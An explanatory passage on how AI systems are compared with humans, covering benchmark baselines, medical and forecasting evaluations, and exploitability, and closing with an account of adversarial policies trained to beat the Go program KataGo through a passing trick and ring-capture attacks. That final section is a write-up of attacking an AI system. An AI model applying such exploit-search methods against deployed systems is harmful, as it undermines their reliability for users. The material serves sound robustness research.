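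The human baseline for ImageNet came from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which tested two people. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. If the second person had supplied the baseline, GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest with an error of 6.7%, would already have counted as superhuman.

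Microsoft's lead over the first annotator was 0.16 percentage points. The margin of error on that annotator's score is 1.96 × √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1500), or about 1.1 points either way, so the test couldn't show which was better. People also had room to improve. On 204 images that both annotators labelled, they were both wrong on only 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%.

The first annotator's mistakes came mostly from gaps in specialist knowledge. About 37% came from confusing similar categories, in a test with more than 120 breeds of dog, and 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet had more trouble than the annotator with small or thin objects and with colour-filtered photographs. Microsoft's system missed 49% of the letter openers, and the paper cautions that its result doesn't show that machine vision is better than human vision in general.

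Image models have improved much since, but labelling errors now limit what the test can show. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a second set that researchers use for most comparisons. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. On images that do show something from those categories, a system that always named an object actually in the picture could match the original label at most 91.4% of the time.

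EVA-02, a specialist image model, scored 91.3% against the original labels with one guess per image. Volkov and colleagues' accuracy figures for each type of image imply that it reproduced the wrong label on at least a third of the mislabelled images, so part of its score came from matching incorrect labels. Correcting the labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%, but EVA-02 was still far ahead at 91.4%.

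### Conversational speech

Speech researchers count the words a transcript gets wrong. If S words are replaced, D are missing and I are added, and the speaker said N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "I think it was Tuesday" and the transcript reads "I think was a Tuesday". One word is missing and one is added, so the error rate is 2/5, or 40%.

Two sets of recorded phone calls became the standard test of conversational speech recognition. Strangers discuss an assigned topic in Switchboard, while friends and relatives chat freely in CallHome, which makes it harder to follow. In October 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's system had matched professional transcribers on both sets. A few months later, IBM measured human transcribers again and got a different result.

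| Source of transcript | Switchboard error | CallHome error |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, March 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's system, August 2017 | 5.1% | not reported |

Microsoft added the recordings to a commercial transcription firm's weekly workload without saying what they were for. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected it. This process gives a good measure of ordinary professional work, but not of the best that people can do. The machine's lead on Switchboard was also tiny, at about 21 fewer errors in 21,400 words.

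Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, describe IBM's more demanding procedure. Three transcribers listened to the audio three or four times, spending 12 to 14 hours on each hour of recording, and a fourth person checked their work. The best of the three beat IBM's system narrowly on Switchboard and easily on CallHome. Saon and colleagues also point out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the systems' training data.

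*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports that Microsoft's next system equalled IBM's best human transcriber on Switchboard. It gives no result for CallHome, where people had led by the most. It concludes that human accuracy covers a range that depends on effort, which is a better description than any single number.

How automatic transcription compares with human transcription still depends on the recording. The best system now gets about 2% of words wrong on speech read aloud and 5–12% on spontaneous speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports an error of 5.14% for an automatic system on American religious radio, while two people who transcribed some of the same clips differed by only 2.57%.

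Results on damaged audio are mixed. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared people and programs at picking out licence plate numbers from distorted radio recordings. People did better than Google's recogniser under every condition. A program built on OpenAI's speech model Whisper did better than people on recordings that used one type of radio encoding and had short bursts of errors.

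### Chinese–English news translation

In March 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for machine and human translations. Raters who overlook mistakes make parity easier to reach under this definition, because they give both translations similar scores.

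The raters were bilingual crowd workers who judged one sentence at a time, which hides some of the errors that matter most in an article. Chinese often omits the subject of a sentence, for example, so a translator may have to check earlier sentences to tell whether the person is "he" or "she". Either choice can look fine in isolation. About half of the test sentences had also been translated into Chinese from English for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the system was partly turning English back into English.

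Two groups re-examined Microsoft's published translations later that year. Antonio Toral and colleagues used professional translators, showed them the surrounding sentences and separated the texts by original language. The human translations came out ahead on texts first written in Chinese. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk also hired professionals and compared ratings of single sentences with ratings of whole documents:

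| Which translation conveyed the meaning better? | Machine | Tie | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |

The human translations' lead on documents was statistically significant, unlike the machine's lead on single sentences. The raters also found the human translations more fluent in both tests. Microsoft's result therefore holds for crowd workers judging isolated sentences, but a human translator would still have served newspaper readers better.

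Since 2019, the organisers of WMT, the annual translation contest that supplied the test set, have shown many of their raters sentences in context. By 2024 general-purpose language models had overtaken dedicated translation systems at the top of the contest, though the organisers still wrote in the title of that year's report that machine translation was "not solved yet".

### Atari games and the human-normalised score

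DeepMind's DQN, published in *Nature* in 2015, learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Points in one game mean nothing in another, so the team converted them to a *human-normalised score*:

100% × (A − R) / (H − R)

A is the agent's average score, R is the average score from random play, and H is the human score. An agent that scores the same as random play gets 0%, and one that matches the human score gets 100%.

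The human was a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes, without sound. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, random play averaged 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. This gives DQN

(401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 30.1 ≈ 1,327%

The human record for the game is 864 points. If that number replaces the tester's score, the same agent gets

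(401.2 − 1.7) / (864 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 862.3 ≈ 46%

The same DQN play is 13 times as good as a human's when the baseline is a player with two hours of practice, and less than half as good when the baseline is the human record. Neither comparison is quite fair. Two hours is very little practice for a video game, and DQN had trained on about 38 days of play for each game. The record, however, is one person's best game after any number of attempts, while DQN's score is an average. DQN was clearly far better than a beginner at Breakout, but it had not been shown to be better than an expert.

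Averaging over games can also mislead. DQN scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of exploration, yet its average over that game and Breakout is about 664%. DeepMind was more careful in its own summary, and counted the games on which DQN reached at least 75% of the tester's score, 29 out of 49.

In 2019 Marin Toromanoff and colleagues proposed human records as the baseline and argued that earlier claims of superhuman Atari play might be inaccurate. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the ordinary human baseline on all 57 games of an enlarged set, though this did not require beating the records. Another DeepMind program, MuZero, averaged 864 points at Breakout, the maximum possible score because the game has two walls worth 432 points each. No program can therefore outscore the best humans at Breakout.

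Researchers have since paid more attention to how quickly agents learn. In 2021 an agent called EfficientZero reached a median of 109% over 26 games after two hours of play on each, about as much practice as the tester had. Agents that have mastered a game can still fail at a slightly altered version of it.

### SQuAD and SuperGLUE

SQuAD tests reading by asking questions whose answers are phrases in a Wikipedia article. By 2023, the human baseline had fallen to 30th place on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) found that much of the machines' lead could come from how people had taken the test.

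For the first version of SQuAD, crowd workers earned $9 an hour and were told to answer five questions every two minutes. At least three workers answered each question. The researchers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the others as the answer key. If that worker marked "1066" and the others marked "in 1066", an exact-match score counted the human attempt as wrong. A system could match any of the workers' answers, including the human attempt, so it had an extra chance of being marked right.

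SuperGLUE's ten language tasks have similar problems. People and systems mostly answered different numbers of questions, as these five tasks show:

| Task | Items people answered | Items systems answered | Human score | Best of five leading systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a yes/no question about a passage (BoolQ) | 100 | 3,245 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 500 | 3,000 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
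| Mark every correct answer about a passage (MultiRC) | 166 | 166 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| Pick the likelier cause or effect (COPA) | 100 | 500 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Decide whether a word has the same meaning twice (WiC) | 300 | 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.7 |

With only 100 questions, the margin of error on the human BoolQ score is about six points, larger than the systems' lead of 3.4.

Pay also varied widely. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports paying its own crowd workers an average of $23.75 an hour, but the workers who set the baseline for ReCoRD, another of its tasks, had earned $3.60. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay made people less careful. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same questions to better-paid workers.

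The answer keys contain mistakes, so a careful reader can lose points for correct answers. One MultiRC question asks what affects an object's motion, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Tedeschi and colleagues also gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen, and the majority disagreed with the official answer on three. Six items are too few to estimate how common such cases are, but they illustrate why 80% could be a respectable human score.

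Systems can also score well without doing the task the benchmark is meant to test. In several datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another, a model can beat simple guessing by reading only the second sentence, because crowd workers tended to write false statements with words like "not". On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, one model's accuracy dropped from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. A person who had never seen the training data couldn't have used either shortcut.

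Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, and that nobody could claim the opposite without better tests. The leading systems in 2023 were specialized, with further training on each task. ChatGPT, which had no such training, scored only 64.6 on WiC.

General models have since improved greatly, and developers mostly compare them on harder tests. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and that leading models had reached 85–88%.

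### Why researchers still use benchmarks

A fixed test is cheap, and anyone can run it on a new system within hours and compare the result with years of earlier ones. A match against a champion may never be repeated. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test people and machines working together, but still supports standalone benchmarks as a fast first check of basic abilities.

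Higher benchmark scores have also often reflected real progress. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure, and models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) notes that people do about equally well on both sets, so the original scores overstated how well models did relative to people. But the models that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too.

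*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) asked people to judge the models' answers and found that more accurate models also made fewer blatant mistakes. But it warned that further gains might come from matching ImageNet's peculiarities, and EVA-02's agreement with wrong labels suggests this has happened. In speech recognition, Saon and colleagues checked their improvements on four test sets that researchers had not used for over a decade, and the improved version of their main model made fewer errors on all four.

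Benchmarks are more reliable for comparing machines with one another than with people. A badly chosen human baseline puts the "human level" line in the wrong place, but it doesn't change which system scored higher.

### Better human baselines

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and proposed a checklist for future ones. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, summarise the common faults as small or convenient samples, different test items for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. Much the same faults undermined the claims about ImageNet and SuperGLUE.

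Human baselines are still poorly reported. Of the 101 visual benchmarks that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. A baseline can also be too high for a fair comparison. For V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants got only 60.6% on a sample of its questions, even with unlimited time, probably because they couldn't zoom in.

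Some standards now specify what developers should report about human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how long they had. A developer that has no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. These disclosures would help readers recognize a weak baseline, though they wouldn't improve it.

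A more ambitious idea is to replace the single human number with a scale based on everyone alive. Romero and colleagues rate the difficulty of a question by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

difficulty = −log_B(p)

With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has difficulty 2. If 3% of people can answer it, the difficulty is −log₁₀(0.03), or about 1.5. The method uses separate scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and adjusts B for each so that a level means the same thing on all of them. Instead of getting a single "human-level" score, a system could then score far above most people in knowledge and closer to them in reasoning. In the first results, current models are further ahead in knowledge than in their other abilities.

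Nobody has tested a representative sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start with results from school surveys and public reasoning tests, then use a language model to estimate how everyone else would do, allowing for age, schooling and other differences. They check the method by using the results of one group within a sample to predict those of the full sample. This is sensible, but it can't show whether the estimates hold for people none of the tests covered.

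The scale is also least certain at the highest difficulties, which matter most for superhuman claims. With B = 10, a question that only one living person could answer would have a difficulty of about 9.9, and an ordinary sample would probably not include that person. To support claims about the very best humans, researchers would still have to find the experts and test them directly.

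## Tests in medicine, biology and weather forecasting

A doctor choosing a treatment has no opponent to beat, and specialists may disagree about which treatment is right. Researchers testing a program at this kind of work can ask other experts to judge its answers, check them against laboratory measurements, or wait for the outcome. They also have to decide whether to test the program in place of an expert or as an aid to one.

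### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN, a Stanford University program from the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Treatment often has to start before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work with incomplete evidence.

MYCIN used several hundred if-then rules that the team wrote with specialists. Under one rule, it concluded with strength 0.7 that an organism was *Bacteroides* if the patient had a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut. MYCIN worked backwards from the question. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could do so, then tried to find out whether their conditions held by using other rules or asking the doctor.

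The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN multiplied a rule's factor by that of its least certain condition. If the doctor was only 0.8 certain that the organism came from the gut, the conclusion got 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the program combined them as

x + y(1 − x)

A second rule worth 0.4 would therefore raise 0.56 to 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.74. Specialists estimated these numbers, which were not probabilities. The formula treats each rule as separate evidence, so it can count a symptom twice if two rules rely on it.

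### The blind rating of MYCIN's treatments

An earlier evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the judges were not blinded and disagreed about the best treatments. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better test. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatments from the same written summaries, and the people could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The team also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

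Eight outside specialists then rated all ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most raters | Cases with a treatable organism missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5% to 62.5%, average 55.5% | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
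| Specialist in training | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Hospital resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN got 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, and the best specialist got 50. With only ten cases, that lead is far too small to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, but the scores suggest that it was about as good as the specialists at this task.

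The ratings also partly measured agreement with the raters' own habits. In one case MYCIN chose penicillin, as did four of the raters. The other four preferred penicillin with a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable, so no one could have received a rating of 100%. The count of missed organisms is more objective, but it favors doctors who prescribe too much. The doctors who treated the patients missed no organisms, partly because they gave two or three drugs in eight cases. In six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

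MYCIN never entered routine medical use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as working only in a research setting. The blind rating could not show whether patients would do better, because nobody was treated on the program's advice. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible. The program ran on a large research computer with no link to patients' records, so a doctor had to type answers to a long series of questions. It could help only with the few kinds of infection its rules covered.

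### AlphaFold and blind prediction

Predictions of protein structure can be checked against experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which can take months or years to find in a laboratory. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. They release only the amino acid sequences. Research groups submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. A program can't score well by memorising the answers, because they aren't public yet.

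The main score, GDT, is the average of four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

The assessors first line up the two shapes. P₁ is then the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is their average, 89.5.

At the 14th contest, CASP14, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. The organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result. On the hardest group of proteins, which had no close match among known structures, its median was 87. Its predicted protein backbones were typically off by about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best group.

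AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information by comparing a protein with related ones from other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded shape. Its neural network uses these patterns to predict the positions of the atoms and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. The network learned to do this from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had published over several decades.

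AlphaFold competed at CASP14 against other programs, some with experts adjusting the results. There was no human score for comparison, because no person can work out the positions of thousands of atoms unaided. "Superhuman" here means that AlphaFold does something no person does without a computer or laboratory. Comparing its predictions with experimental results is more informative, because experiments are how people otherwise find the shapes of proteins.

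AlphaFold 2 gave one fixed shape, though many proteins switch between several and some have stretches with no stable shape. DeepMind had not designed it to predict the effects of single mutations, and the 2020 version handled one protein chain at a time. A prediction can also score well overall but be wrong in the small pocket where a drug would bind. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with experimental data and found that even some of those made with the highest confidence were wrong in places. They recommended treating predictions as hypotheses to check.

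DeepMind extended AlphaFold 2 to groups of proteins in 2021, and by 2022 it had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. It still mostly produces fixed shapes, and it sometimes gives an orderly structure to parts of a molecule that have none. AlphaFold 3 covers more tasks than AlphaFold 2, but all of them concern the structure of molecules.

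### Breast screening with and without AI

CASP measures how accurate predictions are, but not whether they help anyone. A randomised trial can measure a program's effects because it assigns people at random to the new method or a comparison group, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of such a trial in Sweden.

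In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, a Swedish trial assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to this double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI sorted the mammograms so that one radiologist read the lower-risk ones and two read the rest. It also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with AI rather than AI alone.

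The main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that missed them and before the next one, or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. That is 12% fewer, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11. With these numbers, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its aim of showing that AI support wasn't worse by more than a set margin.

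The difference in sensitivity was clearer. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity didn't come with more false alarms.

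The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Since the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, many of the extra ones would probably have come to light later or not at all. Earlier detection can save lives, but it can also lead to needless treatment of harmless cancers. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, which is a sign of real benefit, but the trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

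The trial did show that a screening programme can use AI to reduce radiologists' reading without missing more cancers. In a 2023 interim analysis, the reduction was 44%. This is the best evidence here of a benefit in practice, although it concerns one AI product in one country.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported much larger differences between AI and doctors in a simulation. The system, MAI-DxO, uses a general-purpose language model to play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another looks for evidence against the most likely one, and a third objects to expensive tests.

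Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the test. It uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

1. The doctor or AI system reads a summary of two or three sentences.
2. It asks questions and orders tests. A second language model, which has the full case, reveals only what each request would uncover. If the published case doesn't include a test, this model invents a plausible result.
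3. The doctor or AI system commits to one diagnosis.
4. A third language model compares this with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or more, meaning that treatment would be largely unchanged, counts as correct.

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected that an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests. With the panel, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

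Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these scores:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

Access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 points on the complex cases, which again shows how much a human baseline depends on the conditions. The choice of physicians also mattered, because they were generalists working alone, and a generalist with such a patient would normally call in specialists. In the 2025 version of the study, 17 of the 21 physicians worked in primary care. None of the 21 could look anything up, because the cases are online. They averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%.

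Nori and colleagues described MAI-DxO's performance as superhuman, but they also asked whether it should be compared with one doctor or a hospital's whole team. Nobody tested a team, or specialists on cases in their own field, so the scores show that MAI-DxO beats individual generalists at these simulated cases, but not that it beats the best humans.

None of the 304 patients was healthy or had only a minor complaint. A system that suspected a rare disease in everybody could do well on such cases and still cause great harm in a clinic. Results for more typical emergency cases are therefore more relevant to ordinary care. A separate study of an OpenAI model on emergency room cases found a smaller gap. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world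 test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) points out that the model worked from text alone, whereas doctors also have to use what they see and hear.

MAI-DxO also differs from MYCIN in where its knowledge comes from, because its panel is specialised for diagnosis but runs on a general-purpose model. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the system's improvement came from stronger general-purpose models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results.

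An AI system that scores well on written cases may not do as well in a hospital, and IBM's attempt to use Watson in cancer care is a warning. Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently.

### Hurricane forecasts

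Weather forecasters get this kind of test every day. They publish a forecast before anyone knows the outcome and can measure its error within days. Over a season, these measurements form a record of how well the forecasts perform in real use.

Google DeepMind's weather model learned from large sets of past data instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. The company uses the same model for hurricanes and everyday weather. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

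The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues the official hurricane forecasts for American waters. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compares the NHC's forecasts with those of DeepMind's AI model. Through September 6, 2026, DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than the NHC across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days ahead. It had also beaten the official track forecasts at most lead times in the 2025 Atlantic season. In 2026 it predicted wind strength only about as well as the NHC, and a method that blends several models did better than both.

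Forecasters often express accuracy as *skill*, the improvement over a simple baseline that uses the usual behaviour of past storms and the current storm's motion:

skill = 100% × (1 − forecast error / baseline error)

A forecast that is 60 miles out when the baseline is 200 miles out has a skill of 70%, and a forecast that is worse than the baseline has negative skill. In 2025 an AI model from the European weather centre was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting storm tracks, but its skill at predicting storm strength was essentially negative. Even within hurricane forecasting, being excellent at one task did not make a model good at another. The European centre has since introduced a correction that cut the strength errors to a third of their previous size in its developers' tests on 2025 storms.

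The human forecasters in this comparison are an unusually strong baseline because NHC forecasters see the output of many models. In 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of the blends they use, so the AI beat experts who had computer help, including some from the AI itself. Two seasons of results are good evidence that the AI is superhuman at forecasting storm tracks several days ahead, although forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

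Unlike DeepMind's model, however, NHC forecasters give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because officials can't reverse an evacuation every six hours. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average error, but the predicted track kept shifting. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecasts settled on the right track sooner. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the NHC's operations chief, Dan Brown, also says that an algorithm doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, as a specialist does.

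### Replacing experts and assisting them

The five tests differ in what supplies the right answer, and in how close they come to measuring a benefit in use.

| Test | Source of the right answer | Comparison | Evidence about outcomes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN: blind rating | Specialists' opinions | Program against doctors | Whether experts would approve of the advice, but not whether patients recover |
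| AlphaFold: blind prediction | Laboratory measurements | Program against other programs | Accuracy on new proteins, but not the value to a particular project |
| Mammography: randomised trial | Cancers found at screening and afterwards | Radiologists with AI against radiologists without | Effects on detection and workload, but not yet on deaths |
| MAI-DxO: simulated cases | Published diagnoses | AI against individual generalists | None on treatment or recovery |
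| Hurricanes: running record | The storm's actual path and strength | AI against forecasters who use models | Errors in real forecasts, but not the effect on warnings or evacuations |

Researchers need to compare a program alone with an expert alone to decide whether it should replace the expert, and compare the expert's work with and without the program to decide whether it should assist. A good result in one comparison does not guarantee a good result in the other. MYCIN's scores could not show that doctors would prescribe better after consulting it, and the mammography trial can't show that screening would be safe without radiologists.

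In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues compared doctors using GPT-4 with doctors working without it, and also tested GPT-4 alone. The study included 50 doctors, who scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with the model and 74% with only ordinary references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Despite its accuracy, it helped the doctors little, probably because they didn't know when to trust it or how best to question it. AI assistance worked better in mammography under a more structured arrangement, in which the AI set how many radiologists would read each image and marked suspicious areas for them.

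## What happens when opponents search for weaknesses

Match scores, ratings and benchmark results measure average performance, which is how well a system does against ordinary opponents or on ordinary cases. Its worst-case performance, against the opponent that suits it least, can be much worse. In Go, a program far stronger than any professional has lost almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

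### Exploitability

In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing paper does well on average against people who favour rock, but loses every game to an opponent who notices.

*Exploitability* puts a number on this weakness. For a strategy s,

exploitability(s) = max u(t, s) − v

where u(t, s) is the average gain of an opponent who uses strategy t, the maximum is over every possible t, and v is what the opponent would gain if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, v is zero. Always choosing paper therefore has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, and choosing at random has an exploitability of 0.

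Bowling's team could calculate exploitability for limit hold'em. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can find the ideal opponent for a Go program. But any opponent that beats the program sets a minimum for its exploitability, and researchers can train an opponent, called an *adversary*, specifically to beat it.

Games between programs don't always reveal large differences in exploitability. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that programs closely matched against each other in the card game *Legends of Code and Magic* differed by 28 points against an opponent that learned to beat them. That figure comes from one training run per program, so the true gap could be quite different.

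### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Their training resembled AlphaZero's, with two main changes. They played KataGo instead of themselves, and when their search reached KataGo's turn, they used KataGo's network to predict the reply. They started from random weights against early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger versions that searched more.

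The first adversary won through a scoring technicality. It got KataGo to pass when KataGo appeared to be far ahead, then passed too, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree to remove the adversary's hopeless stones before counting. The computer rules left them on the board, so the territory around them didn't count for KataGo. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely.

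The team then repeated the attack on the patched program. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. A visit is one step of the tree search, and Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo was already superhuman above 128 visits. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched program.

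More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when searching ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

### How KataGo loses a ring of stones

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The adversary starts by building a small group that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's stones join into a ring around it. The adversary then surrounds the ring and begins to fill its liberties.

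KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online guide to the trick, tells players to expect small, slack moves elsewhere on the board, of the kind a program makes when it rates its position as an easy win. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

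Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks the program miscounts liberties. Each layer of its network mostly passes information between neighbouring points, so a natural way to count is for each stone to add its liberties to the total from one side and pass the result along. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree. In a ring, the total can travel back to where it started, and the same liberties get added again. If a ring has three liberties and the total goes round twice, KataGo would count six and evaluate the group as safe.

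A correct counting method would have to track which stones it had already counted, and self-play rarely rewards the network for learning one. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. When he edited the positions to break the ring, KataGo evaluated them correctly, which is good evidence that the ring causes the mistake. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

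Self-play did not expose the flaw because both players had it. A copy of KataGo that doesn't detect the danger to its own ring won't try to attack its opponent's ring either.

### Beating KataGo and losing to amateurs

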